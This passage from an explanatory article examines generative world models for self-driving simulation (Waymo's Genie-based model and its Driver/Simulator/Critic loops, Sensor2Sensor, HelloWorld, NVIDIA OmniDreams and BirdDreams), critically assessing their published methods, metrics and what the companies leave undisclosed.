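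The third control is language, which Waymo calls its most flexible. The demonstrations show street scenes at six times of day and in five kinds of weather, and a prompt can also create an entire scene. Snow in the generated images won't make the car skid unless the software that calculates its motion also accounts for the snow. Similarly, Lu and colleagues generated lidar for a street in light fog but warned that this was not a physical simulation of how fog affects the sensor.

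The controls can also contradict each other, such as when a prompt asks for an empty road but the layout has a lorry on it. HelloWorld's developers say it has no fixed rule for which input takes priority, and Waymo doesn't discuss the problem.

### Leaving the recorded route

Waymo also uses driving action control to simulate a past drive along a different route. In its post, it shows simulations of the original route and a completely new one as evidence of the model's advantage over Gaussian splatting. But it gives no score for either method and doesn't say how far apart the routes were.

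Engineers can see from a tear in a splatted scene that data is missing. A generative model instead fills the gap with a convincing side street that may not match the real one. This is fine for testing how the Waymo Driver handles side streets in general, but if engineers want to know what would have happened at that particular junction, an invented parked car could change the answer.

### Converting dashcam video

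Waymo's model can turn video from an ordinary camera into a simulation of what the Waymo Driver would have seen. The post shows clips from Norway, Arches National Park and Death Valley. Waymo considers this its most realistic and factual kind of simulation because it starts from real footage.

That is true of whatever the camera recorded. But a dashcam faces forward, so the model has to invent most of what the side and rear cameras would have shown and estimate all the lidar distances. Waymo's post includes no check of either. Three months later, Sensor2Sensor tested a model that does the same job.

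The main problem for Wang, Sun and colleagues was a lack of paired examples, since hardly anyone has recorded the same drive with both a dashcam and a full set of Waymo sensors. They created the missing dashcam footage from 100,000 ten-second recordings by Waymo cars, rebuilding each scene in 3D with splatting and rendering it from where a dashcam might have been. For an ordinary saloon car, this meant 1.1 to 1.3 metres above the ground, with the camera tilted by up to 10°. They also imitated the lenses of real dashcams. The model then learned to produce the real Waymo data from the matching artificial dashcam video. Flaws in the splatting affected only the input, so the model wasn't trained to reproduce them.

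The researchers tested the model against known answers, using 1,000 three-second recordings from a camera on a Waymo car's front bumper. The model had to generate the eight camera views and the lidar from each recording. Its lidar had a Chamfer distance of 8.68, compared with 10.02 for X-Drive, an earlier model the researchers adapted to the task. They give no unit, so it is hard to tell how good 8.68 is in absolute terms.

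They also asked 26 people to rank the results of three models on real dashcam and internet video. For dashcam video, people ranked Sensor2Sensor's pictures first 83% of the time and its lidar first 68% of the time. For internet video, they ranked its lidar first 58% of the time. The participants compared generated lidar only with other generated lidar, so their rankings do not show how close any of it was to real lidar. The researchers report that a vehicle detector trained on real lidar gave comparable results on the generated version, but they give no detection rates.

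Wang, Sun and colleagues prefer to start from real video because, they write, when a generative model invents an event, the motion is often physically implausible and the sensor data too poor for validating a self-driving car. They cite text-based scenario generators, not the Waymo World Model. Still, a collision filmed by a dashcam certainly happened, which can't be assumed of the events in Waymo's tornado and elephant scenes.

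### Longer drives with less computing

Some situations, such as two cars negotiating a narrow street, take a while to play out. Waymo says a more efficient version of its model can simulate longer scenes with far less computing and little loss of realism. Waymo shows four examples, including driving around a stopped vehicle on a freeway and up a steep street with motorcyclists. The videos play at four times normal speed, which makes a brief flicker or a vanishing car harder to notice. Waymo does not say how long the runs last, how much computing they save or how their quality compares with the full model's.

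One caption describes the efficient version of Waymo's model as real-time. If Waymo means this literally, the model is much faster than HelloWorld, though it may use far more hardware. Even after Lu and colleagues sped up HelloWorld, it needed about 23 seconds on eight graphics processors to produce each second of driving. They distilled it from 20 noise-removal steps to four and dropped a second calculation at each step, so the network ran a tenth as often. The time to produce 6.1 seconds of driving fell by only two-thirds, from 427 seconds to 143, because compressing the inputs, decoding the pictures and saving the video took as long as before.

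Distillation improved several of HelloWorld's results, although it can reduce quality. The distilled model followed the requested path more closely than the original, and its camera views were more consistent with one another. This may be because the researchers trained the fast model on its own output in the final phase of distillation. These results make Waymo's claim of high realism with less computation believable, but they can't confirm it.

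A faster model can still drift, so Lu and colleagues train theirs to recover from its own mistakes in two ways. They add noise to some of the earlier frames or distort them. They also have the model generate a stretch of video, then train it to predict the real continuation from that imperfect start.

Wang, Sun and colleagues used a similar method for Sensor2Sensor. After normal training, they had the model generate short runs and then trained it again, usually with the generated frames in place of the real ones. This lowered a standard measure of the difference between generated and real video by only about 4%, from 289 to 278. They report that drift is still a problem in runs longer than about 30 seconds, when lidar distances can shift and the sensors can seem to lose their alignment. Waymo hasn't said whether it trains the Waymo World Model this way or when drift becomes noticeable.

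### What Waymo has not disclosed

The post leaves out most of what an outside engineer would need to judge the simulator:

- Waymo has not described the architecture, including how it added lidar to Genie 3, how many cameras the model generates, and at what resolution and frame rate.
- It has not said how much driving data it used for post-training, from which cities, or how it balanced rare events against ordinary driving.
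- The number of parameters, the cost of training and the cost of simulating a mile are all unknown.
- There are no error rates for lidar distances, for following a path or layout, or for objects that appear and vanish. Nor has Waymo said how many generated runs its engineers reject.
- The post mentions only camera and lidar output, but the Waymo Driver also uses radar and microphones. Waymo does not explain whether another program simulates these or the driving software runs without them.
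- Waymo writes that its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds, but not what share of them uses this model. Earlier Waymo simulators often skipped the sensors altogether, which is much cheaper, so the share could be small.

Sensor2Sensor answers none of these questions about the Waymo World Model, which its authors mention only in their review of related work.

Waymo also does not appear to have announced a move to Genie 4. Deutscher's report on the October preview mentions robotics but not driving. Genie 4 generates sound, which might help Waymo simulate an approaching siren. But Waymo built its lidar output and controls on Genie 3, so it would probably have to repeat much of the post-training to switch to a newer model.

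## What does Waymo use simulated driving for?

Waymo uses simulated driving to train its driving software and to test new versions before they go on the road. The fullest account is Waymo's December 2025 blog post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published two months before the company announced its model based on Genie 3. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) linked the post to recent incidents in which pets died. A Waymo spokesperson denied the connection and said the company wanted to show AI specialists how its technology differs from its competitors'.

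Waymo divides the work among three AI systems, all derived from one large network called the Waymo Foundation Model. The Driver drives the car. The Simulator creates situations for training and testing the Driver. The Critic evaluates the driving, both in simulation and on the road, and identifies what needs to improve.

### The Waymo Foundation Model

A foundation model is a large network that developers train on a wide range of data and then adapt to several tasks. Waymo described an early version of its own foundation model in October 2024 and wrote that it was already improving closed-loop simulation, including the simulated behaviour of other road users.

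The model has two encoders, which interpret the car's surroundings, and a decoder, which predicts what will happen and plans what to do. The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects, along with embeddings, which are long rows of numbers that can hold details the list leaves out. This encoder is fast enough to guide braking and steering.

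The other encoder is a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general AI model, and fine-tuned it on driving data. It is too slow to control the car directly but better at understanding unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead and the lane beside it may be clear, but the model can recognise the fire as a reason to turn around. The world decoder uses the output of both encoders to predict what other road users will do, produce a detailed map and propose paths for the car.

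Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov explained on the podcast Cheeky Pint why the model keeps a list of objects as well as embeddings. Waymo built a research system called EMMA that planned a path directly from camera images. It drove well in ordinary conditions, but Dolgov said it was orders of magnitude away from what a driverless car needs. Simulating such a system also takes a lot of computation, because the simulator has to generate every image even when engineers only want to know whether the car gives way.

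A list of objects can take far less data to simulate than camera images. As a rough estimate, eight one-megapixel cameras at ten frames a second produce 240 million colour values a second, while the positions, speeds and headings of 50 road users, updated equally often, come to 2,000 numbers a second. Engineers still need images to test whether the car notices a cyclist in low sun, and Dolgov said Waymo needs both kinds of simulation.

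### Large teachers, small students

Waymo first adapts the Foundation Model to each of the three jobs. The resulting models, called teachers, are too big to run in a car or to simulate and evaluate hundreds of millions of miles in a data centre. Waymo therefore distils each teacher into a smaller student.

Waymo has not published its distillation method, but distillation generally works because a teacher model's output contains more information than a recording. A recording shows only that a human driver braked. A teacher model might assign a probability of 70% to braking, 25% to moving right and 5% to carrying on, and the student model learns from all three.

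The Driver's student model runs in the car, while the Simulator's runs only in data centres, where it makes large numbers of tests practical. The Critic's student model is trained on its teacher model's evaluations and then searches driving logs for problems.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president in charge of onboard software, said in the August 2026 blog post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* that the Critic examines millions of road miles each week and tens of billions of miles in simulation. It is unclear from the wording whether the simulated miles are also a weekly figure.

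The Simulator probably doesn't generate camera and lidar data for most of its simulated miles. Ten billion miles at an average of 30 miles per hour is 333 million hours of driving. HelloWorld takes about 23 seconds on eight graphics processors to generate one second of driving. At that speed, generating sensor data for all ten billion miles would occupy seven million processors for a year. A model that ran in real time on one processor would still need 38,000 processors for a year, or about two million if Waymo simulates that distance every week.

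### The inner loop: practice in simulation

The Driver can learn a lot by imitating recorded driving, but Dolgov said this isn't enough for rare events. Waymo adds reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that score well. The Driver acts in the Simulator, and the Critic helps provide the score. Waymo calls this the inner learning loop.

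Training the Waymo Driver requires closed-loop simulation, because the Driver can't learn the consequences of its actions from a replay. Waymo adds that some events, such as a vehicle suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway, are very hard to test on real roads.

A hypothetical example is a car approaching the wrong way in the Waymo's lane on a two-way street, though Waymo has not published an account of one event passing through its system. If the cars are 100 metres apart and both travelling at 40 miles per hour, they will meet in less than three seconds. In one run the Driver brakes hard, and in another it pulls over to the right. In a third it swerves left just as the other driver returns to that side of the road, and the cars collide. The Critic scores each run, and after many runs with different speeds and distances, the Driver swerves left less often.

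What the Driver learns depends on how heavily the Critic penalises each fault relative to the others. Waymo writes that the Critic evaluates comfort and smooth progress as well as safety and compliance with traffic law. Suppose it deducts 100 points for a collision and 2 for hard braking. If the Driver brakes hard every time, it loses 2 points per run. If it waits for the other driver to move back, and this works in 99 runs out of 100, it loses an average of 1 point. Reinforcement learning would then favour waiting, even though it causes a head-on collision in 1 run out of 100. Braking would score better only if the penalty for a collision were more than 200 points. Waymo hasn't published the scores it uses.

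The simulated driver's behaviour matters just as much. If wrong-way drivers move back 99% of the time in simulation but only 90% of the time in reality, the Driver will have learned to take a risk ten times greater than it appeared in training. Realistic traffic takes extra training. Vanhoucke's Waymo slides, *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, show simulated vehicles that came too close to pedestrians and to the vehicle in front. After further training to match human preferences, they gave way and stopped more like human drivers. But a simulator also needs some drivers who behave badly, so that the Driver can practise dealing with them.

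### The outer loop: from the road and back

The outer learning loop starts with real driving. According to Dolgov, Waymo's cars were covering more than four million driverless miles a week in early 2026, far more than people could review. Suppose one of those cars meets a wrong-way driver and brakes so late that the two vehicles stop a metre apart. There is no crash, but the Critic flags the late braking. Riders and local residents can also report problems.

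Waymo then generates a better response to the same event, perhaps braking one second earlier (18 metres at 40 miles per hour), and uses it to train a new version of the Driver. Waymo tests the new version on the same event in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the fault has gone. Engineers would also want to know whether the change has created a new fault, such as braking hard whenever an oncoming car touches the centre line. Waymo releases the new version only after its safety process, which combines measurements with human judgment, finds no unreasonable risk.

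The two loops can work together. The near miss shows engineers an event they may not have thought of, and the Driver can then practise many variations of it in the inner loop. The wrong-way clip that Waymo published in February shows one way to turn such an event into a test.

Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of people driving its cars. It now has many more driverless miles, which have an advantage as training data because they include the Waymo Driver's mistakes and people's reactions to a car with nobody at the wheel.

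### Can the Critic catch what the Driver misses?

The Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from the Foundation Model, which Waymo presents as a strength because improving that model benefits all three. They could also share its errors. If the Foundation Model overestimates how often wrong-way drivers correct themselves, the Simulator may generate too many who do, the Driver may wait for them to do so, and the Critic may not flag the waiting as a mistake. Waymo acknowledges part of this problem, warning that the Driver risks "grading its own homework" without a good Critic.

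In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), two outside experts criticized the use of simulated data. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called it "AI talking to AI" and asked where the ground truth was. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, said that using simulated data both to build and to validate world models would lead to deaths. Waymo pointed to its safety record on real roads and said that its world model was its most realistic yet, based on internal benchmarks that it didn't publish.

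The outer loop partly addresses Koopman's concern because it starts from real events. But Waymo still relies on the Critic to flag those events and on the Simulator to test the repair.

Waymo also assesses the Waymo Driver against a standard that doesn't depend on the Critic. In June 2026, it introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model of how a careful and competent human avoids a crash, developed with Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). For the wrong-way car, engineers could use ReD to check whether such a person would have braked earlier. In simulation, though, the result would still depend on how the simulated wrong-way car behaved.

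A separate validation layer in the car also checks every path the Driver proposes. It rejects any path that would exceed a physical limit or risk a collision, and it checks the path against traffic law. Waymo added this layer because engineers can't easily tell why a single network that turns images into steering commands made a particular choice.

The validation layer may not be fully independent of the Foundation Model. It also uses AI, and Waymo writes that the model's list of objects makes this kind of validation possible. If the sensor fusion encoder failed to detect the wrong-way car, the validation layer might approve a path towards it. Waymo doesn't say whether the layer has its own way of detecting objects.

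### Which world model runs the Simulator?

Waymo has given two descriptions of what generates its simulations. In December 2025 it wrote that the Foundation Model, which it called a world model, powers the Simulator. In February 2026 it wrote that the Waymo World Model is the component that generates the simulated environments, and did not mention the Foundation Model. After that announcement, Dolgov still described the simulator to Cheeky Pint as one of the three systems derived from the Foundation Model. The episode description for a May podcast interview, Training Data's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026), likewise calls the Foundation Model a "world action model" that powers all three.

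Most likely, a model derived from the Foundation Model determines where the vehicles and pedestrians go, and the Genie-based model turns their movements into camera images and lidar data. Waymo already had a similar process in December. Waymo reduced real scenes to a compact description of the road users and traffic lights, then used generative models to produce sensor data from that description. Text prompts set the weather and time of day. The Genie-based model accepts the same kinds of input, so it may have replaced those earlier models.

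The slides for *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) support this explanation. They list the Foundation Model's outputs as driving actions, predictions about other road users and "other predictions", and the list does not mention camera images or lidar.

It is also possible that the Genie-based model is now a teacher for the Simulator, and that the more efficient version Waymo showed in February is its student. But Waymo hasn't used those terms for it, and this would fit poorly with Dolgov's account, in which the Simulator's teacher comes from the Foundation Model.

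Waymo has not said which model moves the other vehicles in its simulations, and this would affect what a simulated wrong-way car can test. If a model related to the Driver controls that car, it will tend to behave as the Driver predicts. If the Genie-based model controls it, its behaviour may partly reflect the wide variety of video that Genie 3 learned from, which would make it harder for the Driver to predict but not necessarily more realistic. Waymo also has not said whether reinforcement learning uses the Genie-based model's images or only lists of objects.

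### What Waymo thinks simulation can't replace

In February, Waymo wrote that simulating the "impossible" prepares its cars for rare and complex situations long before they encounter them. The last of Thirumalai's ten lessons, published six months later, is that nothing can substitute for fully autonomous miles. He argues that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for driving, because this reveals situations that "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over." Waymo had made much the same point in December, so the lesson doesn't show that it lost faith in simulation after building the Genie-based model.

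The two claims are compatible if simulation prepares a car for hazards that engineers can think of and describe, such as an elephant, while driving on real roads exposes hazards they haven't imagined. But another lesson in Thirumalai's post is that closed-loop simulation can discover some of the rarest events before a car meets them, which could happen when simulated road users interact in a way nobody planned. Waymo hasn't published how many faults it first found in simulation and how many on the road, which would show how much each contributes.

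Waymo also has a commercial reason to stress real miles. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Thirumalai said the company published the lessons to counter the idea that better AI offers a quick route to safe driverless cars. Thirumalai also said that pure end-to-end systems, which turn sensor data directly into steering commands, could not meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale of operation. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with a long head start, and that rapid progress in AI could still prove Waymo wrong.

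Dolgov described an event in San Francisco that supports the case for real driving. A Waymo was edging around a stopped bus when it detected a pedestrian on the far side, slowed and moved further out. The pedestrian then walked into view. Dolgov at first suspected a coincidence, because none of the sensors can see through a bus. But lidar pulses had passed under the bus and returned a faint, noisy trace of the person's moving feet. A simulator could have revealed this ability only if its lidar included such reflections, and a generator that cleaned up the noise under the bus would have removed them.

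## How does NVIDIA's OmniDreams work?

The chipmaker NVIDIA released a driving world model called OmniDreams in June 2026. It generates camera video in short blocks while a driving policy steers the simulated car. Unlike Waymo, NVIDIA published a detailed paper, the code and the weights (the numbers a network learns in training). *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions, neither of which generates lidar data. One generates video for a single forward-facing camera, and the other for four cameras, two facing forward and two covering the sides.

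### Cosmos and the driving data

OmniDreams began as Cosmos-Predict2.5, the general video model that HelloWorld's developers also adapted. That model is part of Cosmos, NVIDIA's family of models for robots and vehicles. NVIDIA (2026) added versions for interactive simulation to the family in November. Cosmos-Predict2.5 had already learned from a huge amount of video how objects look and move, so OmniDreams can generate things that driving recordings rarely contain, such as a mattress on the roof of a car.

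Cosmos-Predict2.5 generates a whole clip at once and uses later frames to refine earlier ones, which a closed-loop simulator can't do. Much of the work on OmniDreams went into removing this dependence on later frames.

The researchers used two collections of recordings from cars with seven cameras, covering 15 countries. The larger one has three million 20-second clips, or 16,600 hours, balanced between city and country roads, day and night, and slow and fast driving. The smaller one has 1.14 million clips, or 4,944 hours, with much better annotations. Its annotations for lanes, crossings, signs and traffic lights come from city maps. Detection software puts a 3D box around each vehicle and pedestrian ten times a second, and interpolation fills in the positions for all 30 frames in each second.

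Basant and colleagues discarded clips with uncertain labels and thinned out repetitive ones, such as straight motorway driving. They gave extra weight to rare weather, construction zones and complicated interactions. They used a vision-language model to caption the clips, so users can later ask for night or snow in words.

### One step of the simulation

Suppose the simulated car is following a van in the rain, and the policy outputs a lane change. In NVIDIA's demonstration, the policy is Alpamayo 1, which takes in camera video and produces a path and a written explanation of its reasoning. It sends the path to AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator. Radiance Fields' *NVIDIA Unveils AlpaSim at CES* describes AlpaSim as a central program that keeps the state of the world, with separate services for rendering, traffic, vehicle control, physics, the policy and evaluation. AlpaSim moves the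 car along its path and updates the positions of the other road users.

A renderer then draws the updated scene layout as each camera would see it, with coloured lines for lanes and shaded boxes for vehicles. When the car moves left, the van's box moves right in the drawing. OmniDreams receives no separate steering command because the drawings already show the effect of steering.

OmniDreams generates the next frames from this drawing, a text prompt and a cache of recent frames. In the first step it also needs a starting picture, which sets the appearance of the street. The new frames go back to the policy, which chooses its next path.

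AlpaSim always has the exact distance between the car's box and the van's box, so it can detect a collision without analysing the video. But the video might not match the boxes. If OmniDreams draws the van half a metre too far away, the policy reacts to the van's position in the video, while AlpaSim uses the van's box to check for a collision.

The cache saves the network from processing old frames again at every step. It holds the first frame of the run plus the latest 24 frames in the single-camera version or 32 in the four-camera version, which is about 0.8 or 1.1 seconds of driving. Genie 3's visual memory reaches back a minute. OmniDreams can work with a shorter memory because the scene layout provides objects' positions. If a cyclist passes behind the van for three seconds, their box continues to move, so they should reappear in the right place. But the cache no longer holds a direct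 record of their jacket, so it might come back in a different colour.

### How four cameras show the same street

OmniDreams uses transformers, as Genie does. They compare pieces of the video with one another, a process called attention. For four cameras to agree on the van's colour and position, attention must also compare pieces from different cameras. With N cameras and T time steps, comparing every frame with every frame, including itself, takes N²T² pairs, so four cameras and eight time steps give 32² = 1,024 pairs.

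OmniDreams divides the work. In temporal attention, each camera's frames draw only on earlier frames and the current block from the same camera. In cross-view attention, the frames from all cameras at one moment draw on one another. Basant and colleagues give the resulting cost as:

O(NT²) + O(N²)

For the same example, this comes to 4 × 64 + 16 = 272 pairs. But the second term counts the cross-view comparisons at only one time step, and the network makes them at all eight. The total should be NT² + N²T, or 256 + 128 = 384 pairs. The reduction is therefore a factor of 2.7 instead of 3.8, and it rises to 3.7 with seven cameras. This error doesn't affect the speeds in the paper, which the researchers measured directly.

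This shortcut makes it harder to keep track of something that crosses from one view to another. Suppose a motorcyclist leaves the left camera's view and enters the front camera's view half a second later. The network never directly compares the old left picture with the new front one. The information has to pass through an intermediate frame, for example from the old left picture to the current left picture and then across to the front. The network can learn to do this because it alternates between the two kinds of attention many times. Basant and colleagues show examples in which the views agree, but they don't score agreement between cameras separately.

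### Training without the future

During training, the researchers mix each compressed video x with random noise ε:

xₜ = (1 − t)x + tε

At t = 0.25, the mixture is three-quarters video and one-quarter noise. The network learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the video towards the noise, and generates video by moving the opposite way.

The researchers first continued training Cosmos-Predict2.5 on the 16,600 hours of driving. For the four-camera version, they added the cross-view attention and a marker for each camera. As in HelloWorld, these additions initially had no effect on the output.

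The researchers then prevented each frame from drawing on later blocks and gave every frame its own value of t, a method called Diffusion Forcing. One frame might have t = 0.1 and the next t = 0.9, so the network learns to continue a nearly clean past into a very noisy future. Next, they added the scene layouts and trained on the 4,944 hours of annotated clips, starting with clips of 93 frames and moving on to 189, or about six seconds.

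The resulting model still needed many noise-removal steps and had trained on real past frames instead of its own output. Distillation addressed both problems. In a method called Self Forcing, the student model generates a whole clip from its own earlier frames, using two noise-removal steps per block. One network then estimates what real driving video looks like, another estimates what the student's video looks like, and the difference between them is used to update the student. Because the comparison covers the whole clip, training penalizes errors that build up over time.

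The researchers used 58,000 difficult, high-quality clips for distillation. They later repeated the distillation with a teacher that could handle longer videos, because the first student's picture began to shift in runs longer than those it had trained on.

### Picture quality and the faster decoder

Basant and colleagues tested the single-camera version on 1,000 clips kept out of training. They measured Fréchet video distance (FVD), a standard measure of how much generated video differs from real video. They also ran existing vehicle and lane detectors on the generated video to check whether it followed the scene layout.

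| Version of OmniDreams | FVD (lower is better) | Vehicle detection (higher is better) | Lane detection (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole clip at once | 26.8 | 0.378 | 0.823 |
| Step by step, before distillation | 31.7 | 0.221 | 0.775 |
| Distilled, original decoder | 24.8 | 0.400 | 0.828 |
| Distilled, fast decoder | 45.4 | 0.376 | 0.813 |

The distilled model did better than the slower model that generates whole clips, which the researchers attribute partly to the carefully chosen clips used in distillation. The published speeds also rely on a simpler decoder, the part that turns the network's output into pixels, and using it worsened FVD from 24.8 to 45.4. On its project page, NVIDIA concludes that making the model run in real time did not reduce quality, which is true of the distillation but not of the simpler decoder.

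The detection scores fell much less, so the fast version may work better for a driving policy than its FVD suggests. The paper doesn't give the detectors' scores on the real clips, so it's unclear how much worse they perform on either version's video than on real footage.

On one GB300, a recent NVIDIA data-centre processor, the single-camera model generates eight frames in 118 milliseconds, or 68 frames per second, at a resolution of 1,280 by 704. With four cameras, one processor takes 1,289 milliseconds to generate 16 frames for each camera, or 12 frames per second, which is slower than real time. Sixteen processors take 151 milliseconds, or 105 frames per second for each camera, so they generate a second of driving in less than 0.3 seconds. HelloWorld is far slower, though it generates seven views.

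The public release offers less than the paper describes. NVIDIA's documentation lists only a single-camera model, which needs about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory. Users can connect a steering wheel or game controller and drive through a street in clear weather, rain or snow.

### Half a second before the world can respond

OmniDreams generates video in blocks of eight frames with one camera, or 16 frames with four cameras. AlpaSim has to supply the positions of the car and all other road users for every frame in a block before the model can start generating it. The car therefore can't change its path until the next block begins.

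At 30 frames per second, a block of eight frames lasts 0.27 seconds and a block of 16 frames lasts 0.53 seconds. A car at 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour) travels 4 metres during the shorter block and 8 metres during the longer one. If the policy could make a new plan ten times a second, the car would travel only 1.5 metres between plans.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out 24 metres ahead, just after a block has begun. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.8 metres to stop. If the policy plans ten times a second, the car stops almost four metres short of the pedestrian. With eight-frame blocks, it stops just over one metre short. With 16-frame blocks, it reaches the pedestrian while still travelling at 5.7 metres per second, about 13 miles per hour. The same policy would therefore pass or fail depending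 on the simulator's block length. This is the worst case, since a pedestrian who steps out at the end of a block causes almost no extra delay.

The policy has to wait for the next block before it can change course, and faster processors don't solve this problem. Sixteen GB300s already generate a 0.53-second block in 0.15 seconds. Basant and colleagues considered letting the policy make new plans during a block, but it would have to do so without new pictures for half a second. They hope future models will generate one frame at a time. The current video compression packs four frames into one unit, so even the smallest block would last 0.13 seconds, or two metres of travel.

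### Longer runs and unusual objects

To measure drift, the researchers generated 20-second runs and compared each five-second section with real video. With the first teacher, FVD rose from 109 in the first section to 409 in the last, compared with 96 to 268 with the teacher that handled longer videos. The second teacher reduced drift considerably, but quality still worsened with every section. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table.

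NVIDIA also reports runs of several minutes without obvious visual collapse. But a run can lose a lot of detail without collapsing, and NVIDIA gives no FVD for runs longer than 20 seconds.

Testers can change a scene through the prompt, the first picture or the scene layout. If someone paints an elephant into the first picture without adding a box for it to the layout, the two conflict, and the elephant tends to distort or move strangely. Basant and colleagues trained another version with the boxes of some moving objects randomly removed, so it learned to keep such objects moving plausibly using only the earlier frames. This makes unusual objects easier to add, but without a box, AlpaSim has no exact position for the elephant.

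### Comparing OmniDreams with a reconstruction

AlpaSim normally uses NuRec, a renderer based on Gaussian splatting. To see whether switching to OmniDreams would change the results of a driving test, Basant and colleagues ran four policies through the same 501 scenes with each renderer. Every run lasted 20 seconds, and AlpaSim provided the same starting positions, traffic and physics. Three were Alpamayo 1.5 policies using four, two or one of the model's cameras. The researchers built the fourth policy from OmniDreams.

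The policies ranked in the same order with both renderers, based on total collisions and road departures. The OmniDreams policy came first, followed by Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two and one cameras. Random rankings of four policies would match only one time in 24. But three of these policies were the same model with different numbers of cameras, and almost any reasonable simulator should show it driving worse with fewer cameras. A better test would use several unrelated policies of similar quality.

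The test is also limited by its scoring rule, which ignored any collision more than four metres from the recorded path. Near that path, NuRec can rely on real images, which is why the researchers treat it as a stand-in for the real road. OmniDreams should be most useful further away, where a splatted scene degrades badly. The test doesn't show whether OmniDreams ranks policies correctly there, or whether either simulator's ranking would hold on a real road.

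The researchers measured picture quality away from the recorded path. They saved the routes that the policies had driven, rendered each one with both NuRec and OmniDreams, and grouped the videos by distance from the original path. Near the recorded path, the two were about equal. Farther away, NuRec's FVD rose sharply, while OmniDreams's stayed much steadier. FVD measures whether video looks like typical driving, so a generated side street could score well even if no such street exists.

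The two methods can also work together. Basant and colleagues adapted OmniDreams to start from a damaged NuRec picture instead of pure noise. The adapted model removed blur and filled in missing patches while keeping the street's layout. NuRec needs much less computing, so a company might use NuRec near the recorded path and OmniDreams only where the reconstruction fails.

### A driving policy built from the simulator

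OmniDreams has to learn something about how traffic moves to predict how a street will look, so the researchers retrained the single-camera version to drive. The new policy takes video from a wide front camera and a telephoto camera, along with the car's own movement over the last 1.6 seconds, and outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds. It doesn't generate video while driving, so the large network runs only once per plan, and a small added network works out the path.

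The comparison was with Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) introduced in March. Like Alpamayo 1, it has about 10 billion parameters, five times as many as the OmniDreams policy. It accepts input from a varying number of cameras and directions phrased as speech, such as "turn left in 200m".

Over 574 scenes of 20 seconds each, the OmniDreams policy collided in 4.2% of runs (equivalent to about 24 scenes) and Alpamayo 1.5 in 6.9% (about 40). Both policies planned ten times a second. OmniDreams can't respond that often, so the images presumably came from NuRec.

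Most of the improvement was in collisions at the rear of the car, which fell from 5.3% to 3.0%. Side collisions fell from 0.6% to 0.4%, and front collisions from 1.0% to 0.9%, a difference of about one scene. Neither policy had a rear-facing camera. The researchers don't specify whether the traffic behind followed its recorded path in this test. If it did, it would have hit any car that drove more slowly than the one in the recording. The OmniDreams policy may then have scored better partly by keeping closer to the human driver's speed, without being any better at avoiding danger.

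The OmniDreams policy shows that a world model can become a good driver, but a result from another group makes it harder to credit the world model for the improvement over Alpamayo 1.5. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a much smaller camera-based policy, with 68 million parameters, that also beat Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. It didn't start from a video generator, and it trained in less than a day on eight processors, using about 1,800 hours of public recordings. Those recordings included about seven hours of AlpaSim's training scenes, which may have helped.

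Alpamayo 1.5 is also no longer NVIDIA's best driving model. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the company announced Alpamayo 2 Super on 31 May 2026 and released its weights on 4 August. The new model has 34 billion parameters, with 32 billion for reasoning and two billion for producing the path. It also uses rear-facing cameras. NVIDIA intends it mainly for data centres, where it can label recordings and train smaller models that run in cars. The company now allows commercial use of the whole Alpamayo family.

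### Who moves the other cars?

OmniDreams renders the traffic, but AlpaSim supplies the path that each vehicle's box follows, usually from the original recording. When the policy brakes, the generated video changes accordingly, but a vehicle behind the simulated car may not slow down. The boxes leave some details to OmniDreams, such as how a pedestrian swings their arms.

AlpaSim can use a traffic model instead of a recording. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* introduces one in which other road users have learned to respond to the car. The company offers it with AlpaGym, a system for training policies by reinforcement learning in AlpaSim. The traffic model would move the van's box, and OmniDreams would draw the result. The van's behaviour would still be generated separately from the video, so an error in the traffic model would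 appear in the video.

*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST, makes the video model predict the traffic itself. Learning this from camera video alone is difficult, because vehicles hide one another and a distant car moves only a few pixels. The model generates two matching videos, one from the front camera and one from directly above. The view from above is a moving diagram of a square area about 69 metres wide, with roads as lines and vehicles as boxes that are red at the front and blue at the back.

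Two networks generate the videos together and exchange information throughout. The diagram helps keep cars apart and moving along the road. The camera view supplies details that the diagram lacks, such as the colour of a traffic light. The researchers trained the model on about 670 hours of annotated driving, starting from a version of OmniDreams that didn't use scene layouts. The model needs only one camera picture to begin a run.

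The diagram also makes the car easier to steer. Each pixel covers about 14 centimetres everywhere in the picture, so when the car drives two metres forward, everything stationary moves down about 14 pixels. BirdDreams shifts and turns its latest diagram to match the requested path, then predicts how the other vehicles will move.

On 200 recorded clips, OmniDreams deviated from the requested path by an average of 3.8 metres. A version that received the path as camera rays, as HelloWorld does, was off by 5.9 metres. An error of 3.8 metres is still about the width of a lane, though some of it may come from the measurement itself, as with HelloWorld.

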